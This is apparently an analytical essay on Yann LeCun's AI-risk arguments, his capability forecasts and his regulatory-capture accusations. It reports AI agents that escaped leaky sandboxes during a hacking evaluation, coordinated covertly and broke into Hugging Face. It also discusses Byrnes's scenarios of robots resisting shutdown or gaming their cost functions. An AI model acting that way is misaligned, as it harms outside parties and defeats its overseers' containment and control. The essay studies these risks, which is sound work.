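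LeCun can reply that engineers will refine detectors by testing them and correcting their errors. That may be enough for many uses. A kitchen robot has a limited number of ways to hurt people, and designers can add ordinary physical limits on its speed and force. The promise of safety by construction is much harder to keep for a machine that invents new plans.

### Byrnes's critique

Steven Byrnes, a researcher who works full-time on how to give brain-like AI safe motivations, examined the 2022 paper in detail in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2023). He concentrated on what the paper calls the intrinsic cost module, a hard-wired part of the system that computes a single number measuring the system's "discomfort". The system tries to keep that number low over the long run. LeCun suggested that the module might include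 versions of pain, hunger and curiosity, along with social drives such as enjoying human company and finding human pain unpleasant.

Byrnes argued that the first group of drives would work against human control. A robot that wants to keep its battery charged has a reason to make sure nobody can stop it from recharging, much as the coffee robot has a reason to stop people from switching it off. A curious robot has a reason to avoid depending on people who might not give it anything interesting to do. He thought that removing these drives would not be enough, because curiosity may be essential for learning, and useful goals such as designing a better solar cell create similar incentives.

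The social drives are supposed to balance this, but the paper describes them in only a few phrases, so Byrnes had to guess how they might work. In his version, people watch video from the robot and score each frame on questions such as whether nearby humans are joyful, whether someone is praising the robot and whether anyone is in pain. Engineers train a neural network to predict a weighted average of the scores, then freeze the network and put it in the cost module.

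Byrnes then described how this could go wrong. A robot that strapped people into beds and kept them on heroin might score very well, since they would be in its company, free of pain and full of praise. He argued that nothing in the design gives a strong reason to believe the robot wouldn't do this, though he did not claim that it necessarily would.

Neural networks are unreliable on inputs far from their training examples, which creates a technical difficulty in two places. The frozen network has to evaluate situations that the human scorers never saw, and a component LeCun calls the critic has to estimate the future cost of plans that nobody has tried. Because the planner searches for low cost, it tends to find cases where these estimates are wrong. Byrnes imagined a robot that enjoys films of happy people, starts editing its own, and discovers odd textures that produce an absurdly high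 score.

One reader objected that the cost module would receive the world model's internal summary of a scene, not raw video. Byrnes agreed that this might reduce one of the problems but thought it would make labeling harder, because people would have to judge internal states they could not easily interpret. He added that the summary keeps changing as the world model learns, while the module that reads it must stay fixed.

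The paper required that module to be "immutable and not subject to learning" to stop behavior from drifting. An immutable module would preserve bad objectives as well as good ones. The requirement also seems to conflict with LeCun's 2019 statement on Facebook that only incompetent designers would leave themselves no way to add new terms when a system misbehaved. The two positions could be consistent if the module is fixed while a system runs and engineers revise it between versions. Safety would then depend on engineers having enough control over the system to replace a faulty version, which immutability does not provide.

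Byrnes anticipated the objection that a vision paper treats everything briefly. He compared the paper to a plan for engineering a new intelligent species. If such a plan included almost nothing about why the species would care about people, he thought researchers should stop and settle that before doing anything else. This goes further than his technical argument, which shows only that the paper did not solve the problem. Byrnes thought the problem could be solved, since some mechanism in the human brain makes most people kind.

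Another author responded to Byrnes's technical objections in LeCun's place. *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form* proposed changes to the architecture that might address them, though it also suggested that researchers study the design as practice even if nobody expected it to work. LeCun has kept developing the approach at AMI Labs, the company he started after leaving Meta. In June 2026, according to Observer's *How Yann LeCun’s Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today’s A.I. Race* (2026), he said the company was building world models that predict consequences and choose actions accordingly. Nobody has yet tested his safety claim on a system with anything like human abilities.

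### Laws, corporations and the decision to stop

LeCun thought critics exaggerated how hard it would be to choose the guardrails, which he likened to laws. On Twitter in spring 2023, he made a similar comparison with corporations, which can do things no individual can but which people control through corporate law.

Yudkowsky, arguing with him, did not accept that corporations are superhuman in the relevant sense. He doubted that all of Meta's employees together surpassed the mathematician John von Neumann in every kind of brilliance. A company can do far more work than one person, but even its cleverest plan comes from human minds, as regulators' plans do. Other critics brought up the East India Company, a chartered corporation that raised armies and ruled much of India before the British government took over.

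The comparison with law supports LeCun's argument by showing that rules can be useful without being perfect, and that societies can improve them after they fail. But laws also rely on courts to interpret vague wording, on most people sharing the values behind the rules, and on police who are stronger than almost anyone who breaks them. A guardrail objective lacks these conditions and can only act on what its detector measures. If it fails in a machine more capable than its overseers, there may be no stronger authority to intervene.

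Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who joined the argument, thought the disagreement was mainly about how much warning people would get and how reliably a company like Meta would stop if it could not find a way to make its AI safe, rather than about corporate law. LeCun was confident that such a company would stop. He wrote that the worst that could happen was that researchers would fail to make the machines safe "and we won't deploy them". He had similarly told the BBC that "if you realise it's not safe you just don't build it".

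That answer is that people will see the threat coming and stop, not that there is no threat. Stopping in time requires tests that detect danger early and companies willing to act on the results while their competitors carry on, so someone who believed the answer would have good reason to support both. It does not account for a company that looks at ambiguous results and wrongly decides to proceed. The Comet's makers put an unsafe aircraft into service without believing it was unsafe.

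### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by themselves, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents were taking part in an evaluation of their hacking ability. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

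METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, published its own account on 26 August, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* It found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to understand how the evaluation's scoring program worked, and were less interested in stealing the answers.

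In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, LeCun told Forlini (2026) that this did not worry him. "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do," he said. He said they should have been in sandboxes, which isolate a program from outside systems, but that the sandboxes were "leaky and horribly designed". He called such incidents "totally preventable" and said that many AI labs lack a basic understanding of cybersecurity. Forlini noted that an OpenAI safety researcher had named the same weakness that week as a main reason AI might do great harm.

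He is right that better containment would probably have stopped the attack, and METR's findings give no reason to think the agents hated anyone or wanted power for its own sake. But his claim that they did what they were told requires a loose reading of their instructions. OpenAI had asked them to do well in an evaluation, not to attack another company or organize on a shared board. If METR understood their motive correctly, the agents pursued an assigned goal by unintended means, which is the failure that guardrail objectives are meant to prevent.

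The agents were built on LLMs, which LeCun had long called uncontrollable, so the incident doesn't test his own design. It is more relevant to his analogy. People survived the failure and noticed it, although the victim announced the break-in four days before OpenAI traced it to its own agents. In August, OpenAI said it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). This supports LeCun's expectation that companies respond to failures they can see. But OpenAI responded after the harm, and his argument about dangerous AI requires companies to stop before it.

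The sandbox also had to withstand hundreds of agents that could work together to look for its weak points, whereas a turbojet strains its casing without searching for flaws in it. Containment that holds against one generation of agents may therefore not hold against the next.

Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, agreed with LeCun about the cause and said the break-in was the "responsibility of OpenAI management". Perfil's *Yann LeCun, un padrino que no tiene miedo*, an opinion column, observed that they drew opposite conclusions, with LeCun seeing nothing to fear and Bessent thinking the companies should answer for what had happened. Bessent's conclusion fits the engineering analogy better. Airline crashes were preventable, but preventing them took investigators who published the causes and regulators who could ground planes.

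## LeCun's capability predictions against the record

LeCun's comparison with jet engines assumes that engineers will have time to find and fix what goes wrong, which depends on how soon dangerous systems arrive. When he called the fear of catastrophe premature, he was forecasting that timing, and people can check his forecast against events.

LeCun often combined the claim that LLMs alone will never reach human-level intelligence, which is still an open question, with claims that LLMs cannot do particular things, such as reason, plan or do mathematics. Several of these narrower claims proved wrong within about two years.

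### Nine claims and their results

LeCun made most of the claims below in two interviews with the podcaster Lex Fridman, one in 2022 and one in March 2024 (published as the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*), and in the Harvard slides he presented that same month. Futurism's *Sora Not Sorry* and Business Today quote two of his posts, and Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* quotes a 2025 interview.

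| Date | Claim | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Self-supervised learning is "the best shot at the moment" | It became the basis of every major LLM | Right |
| 2022 | AI systems lack "as much common sense as a house cat" | They passed cats at anything verbal, but not at moving through the world | Too vague |
| February 2024 | Modeling the world for action by generating pixels is "doomed to failure" | Generated video became convincing, but its value for planning is unsettled | Open |
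| March 2024 | The growth of errors in LLM answers is "not fixable (without a major redesign)" | LLMs with further training now write long, correct solutions | Wrong |
| March 2024 | LLMs are not good for "reasoning, planning, math" | This was fair at the time, but they have since solved research-level problems | Wrong as a lasting limit |
| March 2024 | Most of what babies learn about the physical world is "just not present in text" | LLMs handle everyday physics in words, but are weaker at judging video | Open |
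| March 2024 | Systems that plan their answers will be "extremely different" from LLMs | Reasoning models arrived that year, and they were LLMs with further training | Wrong |
| 2025 | Nobody will reach human-level AI "by just scaling up LLMs" | No system matches people at everything, and developers now do much more than scale | Open |
| April 2026 | "Mythos drama = BS from self-delusion" | The post does not specify which claim about the model is false | Too vague |

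Nine claims are too few for a meaningful success rate, and a different selection would give a different score. The more useful finding is that LeCun did well at predicting how machines would learn and badly at predicting what LLMs would remain unable to do.

### The bet on self-supervised learning

In the early 2010s, most successful neural networks learned from examples that people had labeled by hand. From 2014, when he was building up FAIR, LeCun pushed instead for self-supervised learning, in which developers hide part of a text, image or video and train the network to predict it from the rest. The hidden part serves as the correct answer, so nobody has to label the data.

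LeCun based his argument on how much information a machine gets from each training example. A label that picks one of 1,000 categories carries a little under 10 bits. Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards, supplies a single number every so often. A hidden stretch of video contains far more information than either, so a machine that tries to predict it has far more to learn from.

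LLMs learn this way, and LeCun told Fridman in 2024 that they were an "incredibly impressive demonstration" of the idea. But in a 2026 conversation with Manyika, he admitted that he had not expected language processing to be the method's main success. He had hoped for more from video.

This was the second time LeCun had been early. In the mid-2000s, convolutional networks, the image-recognition design he had helped to pioneer, often did worse than hand-tuned methods because datasets were small and computers slow. Larger datasets and graphics chips later reversed that result. LeCun gave Fridman this example in 2022 and said he did not mind if the field took another "five or 10 years" to accept his current ideas. That window runs to 2032, so most of the industry's disagreement with him today is weak evidence that he is wrong.

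LeCun has not always been a critic of LLMs. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing rival, recalls in *Gaslighting and reality in AI* that in 2019 LeCun played down his objections to GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, because Marcus had tested it on math, which nobody had trained it to do. By 2022 LeCun was calling current methods "necessary but not sufficient". *How New are Yann LeCun’s “New” Ideas?* quotes this with some irritation, because Marcus had argued much the same in 2018. The claim that current methods are not sufficient is the careful version of LeCun's view, and nothing LLMs have done since contradicts it.

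### Can a machine learn physics from text?

LeCun doubts LLMs mainly because he thinks most human knowledge comes from seeing and handling things. He supports this by comparing an LLM's training text with what a child sees. An LLM of early 2024 learned from about 10¹³ tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At two bytes each, that is 2 × 10¹³ bytes, which would take a person 170,000 years to read at eight hours a day. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry roughly 20 megabytes a second. The child has taken in about 1.1 × 10¹⁵ bytes through the eyes, more than fifty times as much as the LLM.

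Fridman objected that language is already compressed. He said that if he knocked a cup over and LeCun made fun of him, the joke would contain the fact that cups fall, and with enough jokes a machine could work out how gravity works. LeCun agreed that language is compressed but thought this made text harder to learn from, because self-supervised learning relies on redundancy in the data. He also thought people rarely write down what everyone already knows.

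The calculation is weaker than it looks because it counts the data that reaches a child's eyes rather than what the child learns from it, and one moment of vision is usually almost identical to the next. A child blind from birth receives none of this visual data and still learns that objects fall. LeCun could answer that the child learns this through touch, which he credits with a bandwidth similar to that of vision, but if touch can replace vision, nobody knows how small a share of the total sensory data would be enough.

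In 2022 LeCun said that even a far larger successor to the GPT models of the day would not learn that pushing a table also moves the object sitting on it, because he thought no text explained this. Critics have repeated the example ever since. Chatbots were soon answering questions about this correctly, either because the fact was in the text after all or because the models inferred it, and both possibilities count against him. The example does not refute his broader claim, though, because answering a question about a table is much easier than predicting how a pile of dishes will shift when somebody pulls out the bottom plate.

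The test has also become harder to run, because most leading models now learn from images as well as words. LeCun had predicted this and called it cheating, with language used as "a crutch" for poor vision. Some evidence supports his complaint. In 2025, Meta researchers tested V-JEPA, a system that learns from video along the lines he proposed, against models such as Google's Gemini. According to The Decoder's *Meta AI chief scientist LeCun's latest comment reveals deep industry split*, V-JEPA performed much better on intuitive physics and needed far less training data. However, LeCun's own employer ran the comparison, which was between a specialized system and general-purpose ones.

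### Predicting video

V-JEPA is deliberately designed not to generate video. LeCun explained the difficulty of predicting video to Fridman with a sentence about a cat chasing something in a kitchen. A language model can represent its uncertainty about what the cat is chasing by scoring every word in its vocabulary, with high scores for "mouse" and perhaps "lizard". A video has endless possible continuations that nobody can list, and LeCun said of representing that uncertainty in 2022, "We just have no idea how to do this properly."

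LeCun's solution was to have the system predict a summary of a scene. If a car drives past trees on a windy day, the system should register that the leaves are moving and ignore where each leaf goes. V-JEPA's developers hide the same region of a clip over about 16 frames and train the model to predict an abstract description of the complete clip that leaves out unpredictable detail.

In February 2024 OpenAI presented Sora, which generated realistic video from written descriptions, and suggested that such models might become general simulators of the physical world. Sora showed that developers could produce plausible video without solving the problem as LeCun had posed it. LeCun replied that generating pixels was a wasteful way to model the world "for action", a narrower claim than many people took it to be. The Decoder reported his view in *Meta's chief AI researcher says OpenAI's "world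 simulator" Sora is a dead end*.

Good-looking video is weak evidence against LeCun's post, because a film needs only one believable continuation, while a robot has to know what will happen if it turns left. He became so confident because FAIR spent about ten years trying to learn useful representations by predicting pixels and failed. That failure is not strong evidence for his post either, since other laboratories may succeed with more computing power and different methods.

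### The house cat

LeCun often said that AI was less intelligent than a cat. He told Fridman in 2022 that a cat, with about 800 million neurons, has an excellent model of intuitive physics and can work out how to get what it wants. At the Viva Tech conference in Paris, he said that LLM-based AI was not even as smart as a dog, according to Citi Newsroom. He made the comparison again at the 2025 Paris summit, as Brodsky reported in *Tech leaders eye world models as link to smarter AI*.

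LeCun's comparison of AI with cats has held up well as a claim about physical skills. His related examples were a ten-year-old who learns to fill a dishwasher at the first attempt and a seventeen-year-old who learns to drive in about 20 hours. The big advances since then have mostly been in software. The comparison cannot be judged as a ranking of intelligence without deciding how to weigh catching a mouse against proving a theorem.

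The comparison with cats matters more when LeCun uses it to measure danger. He posted that a system smarter than a cat should come before any worry about superintelligence. This assumes that machines will acquire abilities in roughly the order that animals did, and they have not. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did so without physical skills that a cat has, such as jumping onto a window ledge.

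### The error-compounding argument

LeCun also put into a formula his complaint that each piece of text an LLM produces risks taking the answer off course. Suppose each token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct ones. If the errors are independent and the model can never recover from one, the chance that an answer of n tokens is correct is

P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

The chance that an answer is correct shrinks quickly as the answer gets longer. With an error rate of 1% per token, an answer of 100 tokens has about a 37% chance of being correct. At 1,000 tokens, or roughly 750 words, the chance is about one in 23,000. LeCun concluded on his slide that such models were "doomed".

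The result changes completely if the model can catch and repair its errors. If it repairs a share r of them, the rate that matters is e × (1 − r). For the same answer of 1,000 tokens and the same error rate of 1%:

| Share of errors repaired | Effective error rate | Chance of a correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01 | 0.00004 |
| 90% | 0.001 | 0.37 |
| 99% | 0.0001 | 0.90 |
| 99.9% | 0.00001 | 0.99 |

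The slide did not state the assumption of independence, but LeCun stated it when Fridman asked, calling it "a very strong assumption". Real errors are not independent. Most tokens in an answer are easy, and a few, such as those that set the method in a proof, account for nearly all the risk. A model can also notice and correct a wrong step, so its final answer can still be right even though the text contains an error.

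Dependence between errors can also make them more likely. A model trained to continue text by people must continue its own text when it writes. One mistake can leave it continuing text unlike its training data, where another mistake is more likely. Fridman suggested that a model might return to the truth because training data contains more truth than error. LeCun disagreed, arguing that training cannot cover every question, a point he later repeated to Manyika. He expected "complete nonsense" on questions unlike the training examples. People had already shown that a string of random characters, or a few words translated into another language, could derail a model.

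### Reasoning models

Later in 2024, OpenAI released o1, an LLM that writes out its reasoning at length before it answers. Developers train such models by reinforcement learning, rewarding them when the final answer is right. The model practices continuing its own text, including its mistakes, and learns to check steps and start again. OpenAI reported that o1 did better when it spent longer on a problem, whereas under LeCun's formula every extra token should have made it worse.

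Another of his arguments had pointed toward this result. He told Fridman that an LLM does a fixed amount of computation for each token, so it cannot think harder about a hard question as people do. But he added that total computation is proportional to the length of the answer. Reasoning models use this by writing more, and so computing more, on harder problems.

LeCun correctly expected systems that plan their answers to appear within a few years, but he was wrong about their design. He had imagined a system that would search among abstract "thoughts" for the best one and only then turn it into words. He had also advised researchers to abandon reinforcement learning except to correct a planner whose predictions had failed. In fairness to him, reinforcement learning works in these systems because the model has already learned so much by self-supervision that a little feedback is enough to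 steer it.

Reasoning models are trained in a new and important way, but they still write one token after another, which is the feature LeCun blamed in his formula. This weakens the argument that they are the "major redesign" he allowed for on his slide.

### The evidence in autumn 2026

The non-profit METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR put the horizon at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, the leading model of 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025, though a later correction lowered recent figures by up to 20%. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, and METR warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) that its tasks could not reliably measure anything longer.

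Models have improved even faster at mathematics. In July 2025, the institute Epoch AI launched FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems, and the best model solved about 5% of them. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected and slightly smaller set, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

ARC-AGI-3 tests something closer to what LeCun says LLMs lack. It puts the player in unfamiliar puzzle environments without instructions, and people can solve all of them. The best AI score when it appeared in March 2026 was 0.5%. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), the ARC Prize Foundation reported 62.7% for Astra with its standard software and 99.9% with software that includes OpenAI's own tools for managing what the model keeps in view. That difference gives LeCun's position some support, because he lists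 persistent memory among the essentials that LLMs lack. When Fridman asked him in 2022 about an earlier test by the same designer, François Chollet, he said it was outside his "radar screen", so he had not committed to a prediction about the result.

These scores make it very hard to defend the flat claim that LLMs cannot plan. Yet the description of the podcast episode Unsupervised Learning *Ep 86* (May 2026) still lists that claim among LeCun's reasons for calling them a dead end. He may mean that they do not plan in his sense, with a world model, and that could be true. But how an AI agent gets through a 16-hour task matters little to anyone worried about what it might do.

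LeCun has better evidence on reliability. A 50% success rate is poor for most jobs. If failures occurred at a constant rate, as his formula assumes, a model that completes half of all 16-hour tasks would reach 99% only on tasks shorter than about 14 minutes. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents had needed human intervention in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks they completed successfully. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers behind the questions rejected both results. None of the tests above involves physical tasks.

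LeCun's post about Mythos is hard to assess because its meaning is unclear. Anthropic had reportedly held the model back because of its hacking ability, and LeCun called the episode self-delusion. He might have meant that the model was weak, that it was strong but not dangerous, or that Anthropic was making a show of its caution. METR's figure suggests that it was not weak. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that three models, including the later Mythos 5, had broken into real organizations during badly configured tests, according to the Anadolu Agency. The break-ins show that concern about such models had some basis, but not that Anthropic was right to withhold the earlier one.

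### "LLMs alone" and human-level AI

Scott Alexander's *My Bet*, an Astral Codex Ten post about Gary Marcus, describes what usually happens to such claims. A critic lists simple tasks that a model fails, a bigger model passes them, and the critic moves on to slightly harder ones. LeCun's specific claims about what models cannot do have often followed the same pattern.

LeCun's general claim that LLMs will not lead to human-level intelligence has not been disproved, and he has repeated it more forcefully since leaving Meta. In January 2026 he told The New York Times that the industry would reach a dead end after spending hundreds of billions of dollars, according to an excerpt in New Savanna's *Turing award winner, Yann Lecun, doesn't believe that LLMs are the way* (2026). In April he told an audience that "AI sucks," according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses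 a new approach to AI* (2026). French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled* reported that at Viva Tech in 2026 he acknowledged LLMs were superhuman at translation and some coding, but still saw no path from them to human-level intelligence.

No system has disproved LeCun's claim that pure LLMs will not reach human level, but it is becoming unclear what would, since he no longer counts some newer systems as pure LLMs. If one of them reached human level, he could say that it was not a pure LLM. That might be accurate, but his claim would then offer no reassurance about the products AI companies are building. To make it a useful forecast, he would have to specify in advance which additions count as a new design and name a task that systems without them will still fail in, say, 2030.

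His forecasts of when human-level AI would arrive were usually vague. In 2022, he was not sure whether self-supervised learning would lead to human-level intelligence or only cat-level intelligence. According to The Decoder's *Meta's AI chief says OpenAI's and Google Deepmind's AI optimism is overblown*, he told the Financial Times in October 2023 that human-like AI still needed several "conceptual breakthroughs". In the March 2024 slides, he placed the field "nowhere near" human level. He was more specific that October, when he wrote on X that human-level AI was several years away, if not a decade.

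A decade is short compared with the several decades that airliners needed in LeCun's own analogy, so by his own numbers it was not premature to start work on safety.

### Do the failed forecasts weaken his other arguments?

LeCun's record on capability predictions does not affect his argument about dominance, because whether intelligence brings a desire for power does not depend on when intelligent machines arrive or on how well he predicted benchmark results.

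The record weakens LeCun's engineering argument more. He expected a harmless, rat-like system to come first, but today's systems outperform most mathematicians at some problems and still lack a rat's sense of the physical world. Engineers may never have a system that is obviously rat-like and safe to learn from. The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark also went from almost unsolved to mostly solved in six months, a pace that leaves little time for the patient refinement he described.

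LeCun's dismissal of rivals also relied on his view of capabilities. In 2025 he called Amodei "deluded about the dangers and power of current AI systems." This was partly a claim about their power, and on that point Amodei's expectations have so far been more accurate. But correct predictions about benchmarks do not settle the question of extinction, which depends on what capable systems would do and whether people could stop them.

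Even if LeCun is right that LLMs are a dead end, this is only temporarily reassuring. He believes that machines will surpass people by another route, and he left Meta to pursue it. How soon that happens would then depend partly on how quickly he succeeds.

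## The accusation that warnings serve regulatory capture

LeCun believed catastrophe was remote, and he explained the repeated warnings from the heads of leading AI companies as an attempt at regulatory capture. He thought the main targets were developers who gave their models away.

### The posts of October 2023

On 29 October 2023, three days before the British government opened its AI Safety Summit, the physicist Max Tegmark told LeCun on X that "snark and corporate lobbying alone" could not refute the case for existential risk. He listed Hinton, Bengio, Russell, Altman, Hassabis and Amodei among the people who made that case. LeCun replied that Altman, Hassabis and Amodei were the ones lobbying, and that they were "attempting to perform a regulatory capture of the AI industry". He said Tegmark, Hinton and Bengio were "giving ammunition" to people who wanted to ban open AI research, according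 to DailyAI, which reproduced the posts. The Decoder's *Meta-AI chief Yann LeCun fears bleak AI future* reports that LeCun said most academics supported open research, and named Russell, Hinton and Bengio as exceptions.

LeCun expected AI systems to become the store of all human knowledge. If governments regulated open models out of existence, he wrote, a few companies from the American West Coast and China would control people's "entire digital diet". He wanted open platforms that anyone could contribute to, like Wikipedia.

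On 1 November he wrote that regulating products was fine, and necessary for something like driving assistance, but that he opposed regulating research and development, particularly through "arbitrary limits on computation levels". This distinction is hard to apply to open weights, because publishing a model's weights both shares research and releases a product.

Hassabis answered on 31 October in a CNBC interview, which NBC Chicago published as *Google DeepMind boss hits back at Meta AI chief over ‘fearmongering’ claim*. He denied seeking regulatory capture and described three kinds of risk: present harms such as deepfakes and bias, misuse by bad actors, and the longer-term difficulty of controlling very capable systems. He wanted to discuss regulation early and not "on the eve of some of these dangerous things happening". But he also called misuse a question of "proliferation" and of who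 has access to the systems, so LeCun was right that open release was at stake, whatever Hassabis's motives.

Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the research team Google Brain, took LeCun's side. He had taught Altman machine learning at Stanford, according to SiliconANGLE (2023). Ng told the Australian Financial Review that some large companies would rather not compete with open source, "so they're creating fear of AI leading to human extinction", as quoted in Business Insider's *AI's most famous leaders are in a huge fight* (2023). In *Exaggerated Fear of AI Is Causing Real Harm*, a letter in his newsletter The Batch, he wrote that lobbyists for some large companies were telling governments to require licenses for large models, and that this would impede open-source development. He added that speakers, non-profits and legislators could also gain from spreading fear. Ng had a financial interest himself,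 since he runs a fund that invests in AI start-ups.

A Google memo that leaked earlier that year gives the accusation some support. In it, a Google employee wrote that open-source developers were doing with $100 what the company struggled to do with $10 million. The memo shows that someone at Google saw open models as a commercial threat, but not that the company warned about extinction in order to stop them.

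### Are the warnings sincere?

Hinton replied to Ng that he had left Google to speak freely about the threat, which did not fit the idea of a Big Tech conspiracy. LeCun then told Hinton that he and Bengio were "inadvertently" helping the companies, so LeCun was not accusing either of them of bad faith. Some other signatories of the 2023 extinction statement are even harder to suspect of a commercial motive. The Center for AI Safety lists the environmental writer Bill McKibben and the climate scientist Alan Robock, neither of whom sells AI.

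LeCun was less consistent about the executives. On 31 October he posted that at least one big company, meaning Meta, was "not lying about AI existential risk". VentureBeat's *AI pioneers Hinton, Ng, LeCun, Bengio amp up x-risk debate* reports that he then wrote that he had not used the word "lying". He now said that some of the leaders were "genuinely worried", but that they exaggerated the danger and had a superiority complex that made them trust only themselves with AI.

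Garrison Lovely, a freelance journalist, examined the claim that extinction warnings are a Big Tech ploy in a December 2024 post for The Obsolete Newsletter. He reasoned that if such warnings served the industry, its richest executives would be spreading them. Most played down the danger instead. Microsoft's Satya Nadella said he was "not at all worried" about the arrival of human-level AI, Jeff Bezos called the fear overhyped, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang compared AI to a microwave oven. Among the heads of the largest technology companies, only Elon Musk had said that AI threatened humanity's existence.

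This is good evidence against an industry-wide plot, but weaker evidence against LeCun's accusation, which concerned three companies that sell access to their own models. Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon sell chips or computing power to many developers and could lose customers if regulation reduced the number of developers.

Lovely also pointed out that in early 2015, before OpenAI existed, Altman called superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival, and that he played the danger down as the company grew. One reader replied that someone who used fear to raise money and dropped it when it became inconvenient would have behaved the same way. An anonymous employee of a leading AI company told Lovely that the founders' concern was usually genuine, even "in very private settings". This is not strong evidence, but nobody has produced comparable testimony that the founders were pretending.

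Some critics accused the companies of a different scheme. Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, argued that Big Tech used talk of extinction to promote its products and protect its position, and that this talk drew attention away from present harms such as copyright theft and job losses. A company with that aim would welcome vague talk about the future but resist binding rules, whereas a company seeking regulatory capture would ask for them. Schneier on Security's *AI Risks* (2023) described the public warnings as a battle among factions, some alarmed by the distant future, some by existing chatbots and deepfakes, and some moved by possible revenue, though one person can have several of these motives.

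### How a rule can benefit the companies it binds

The economist George Stigler gave the idea of capture its modern form in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He argued that industries often seek regulation and that it usually ends up serving them. A rule that keeps out competitors is worth a great deal to a few companies, so they organize to get it. Millions of customers pay for it, but each loses too little to fight back. One of his examples was the US Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not allowed any new major airline to start up since its creation in 1938.

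Bruce Yandle, another economist, explained in 1983 why such rules often have honest supporters too. In parts of the American South, Baptists campaigned for laws that closed liquor stores on Sundays because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, liked the same laws because they profited when their legal competitors closed for the day. The Baptists supplied a moral argument that politicians could repeat in public. LeCun's posts put Hinton and Bengio in the position of the Baptists, and Altman, Hassabis and Amodei in that of the bootleggers. Once he granted that some executives were genuinely worried, those executives fit both roles.

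Compliance costs are one way regulatory capture can happen in AI, for example if a safety law requires tests, audits and paperwork that cost every developer, large or small, $10 million a year.

| Developer's annual revenue | Cost as a share of revenue | Cost if the law exempts developers below $500 million |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million | 20% | None |
| $1 billion | 1% | 1% |
| $10 billion | 0.1% | 0.1% |

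The first developer may have to close, while the largest will barely be affected. The largest can even profit from the law. If the law drives out enough small rivals to raise its sales by 1%, or $100 million, it earns an extra $20 million at a 20% profit margin, which is more than the $10 million it pays for compliance.

Exempting small developers reverses the effect, because they pay nothing and stay in business while the largest company loses $10 million. But the billion-dollar company still pays ten times as large a share of its revenue as its bigger rival, so even a law with an exemption can favor the largest companies over mid-sized ones. Whether a safety law protects incumbents therefore depends on its details, such as which companies it exempts.

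### Liability for modified copies

Open-weights developers also face a danger that an exemption for small companies does not remove. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can monitor its use, block suspicious requests, close accounts and correct faults. A developer that publishes the weights cannot do any of this for copies other people run, and those people can train the safeguards out of them.

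Suppose a law makes a model's original developer pay $1 million each time someone uses the model, modified or not, for a serious crime, and 100 people try. A company that stops 95 of them on its own servers would owe $5 million, while the developer of an open model would owe $100 million if all 100 succeeded with modified copies. The open model's developer might also be unable to buy insurance, because an insurer would have to price the risk of strangers misusing the model for as long as copies exist. The cheapest way to comply would be to keep the weights private.

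LeCun had good reason to fear such rules. But a rule can burden one kind of product more than others because that product carries more risk, just as a tax on smoke falls hardest on the factories that emit the most. People who want to protect open models from this liability have to show that the benefits of openness outweigh the added danger, or that somebody else, such as the person who removed the safeguards, should pay.

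### From Altman's license to the state laws

In May 2023 Altman told a US Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI models above a certain level of capability and take licenses away from companies that broke safety standards. He added that he did not want to slow down small companies or open-source projects. His proposal fits Stigler's theory better than any other in this dispute, because a license controls who may enter the market. The threshold would have protected small developers at first. But if it stayed fixed, more of them would have crossed it as computing became cheaper, and they would have found it harder to apply than a company with lawyers in Washington. Congress did not create the agency. By May 2025, Altman was telling senators that requiring government approval before releasing a model would be disastrous.

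California's Senate Bill 1047, which state senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, is a better test because companies had to take positions on a detailed text. The final version covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, hire outside auditors and be able to shut down the copies they controlled. The aim was to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties or a cyberattack that did at least $500 million in damage. The state's attorney general could have sued developers who broke the rules.

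The bill also transferred responsibility for a modified copy of a covered model to anyone who spent more than $10 million on training it further. Below that amount, the original developer still had to take reasonable care that the modified model did not enable critical harm. Removing safeguards costs far less than $10 million, so this rule put more pressure on Meta than on companies with closed models.

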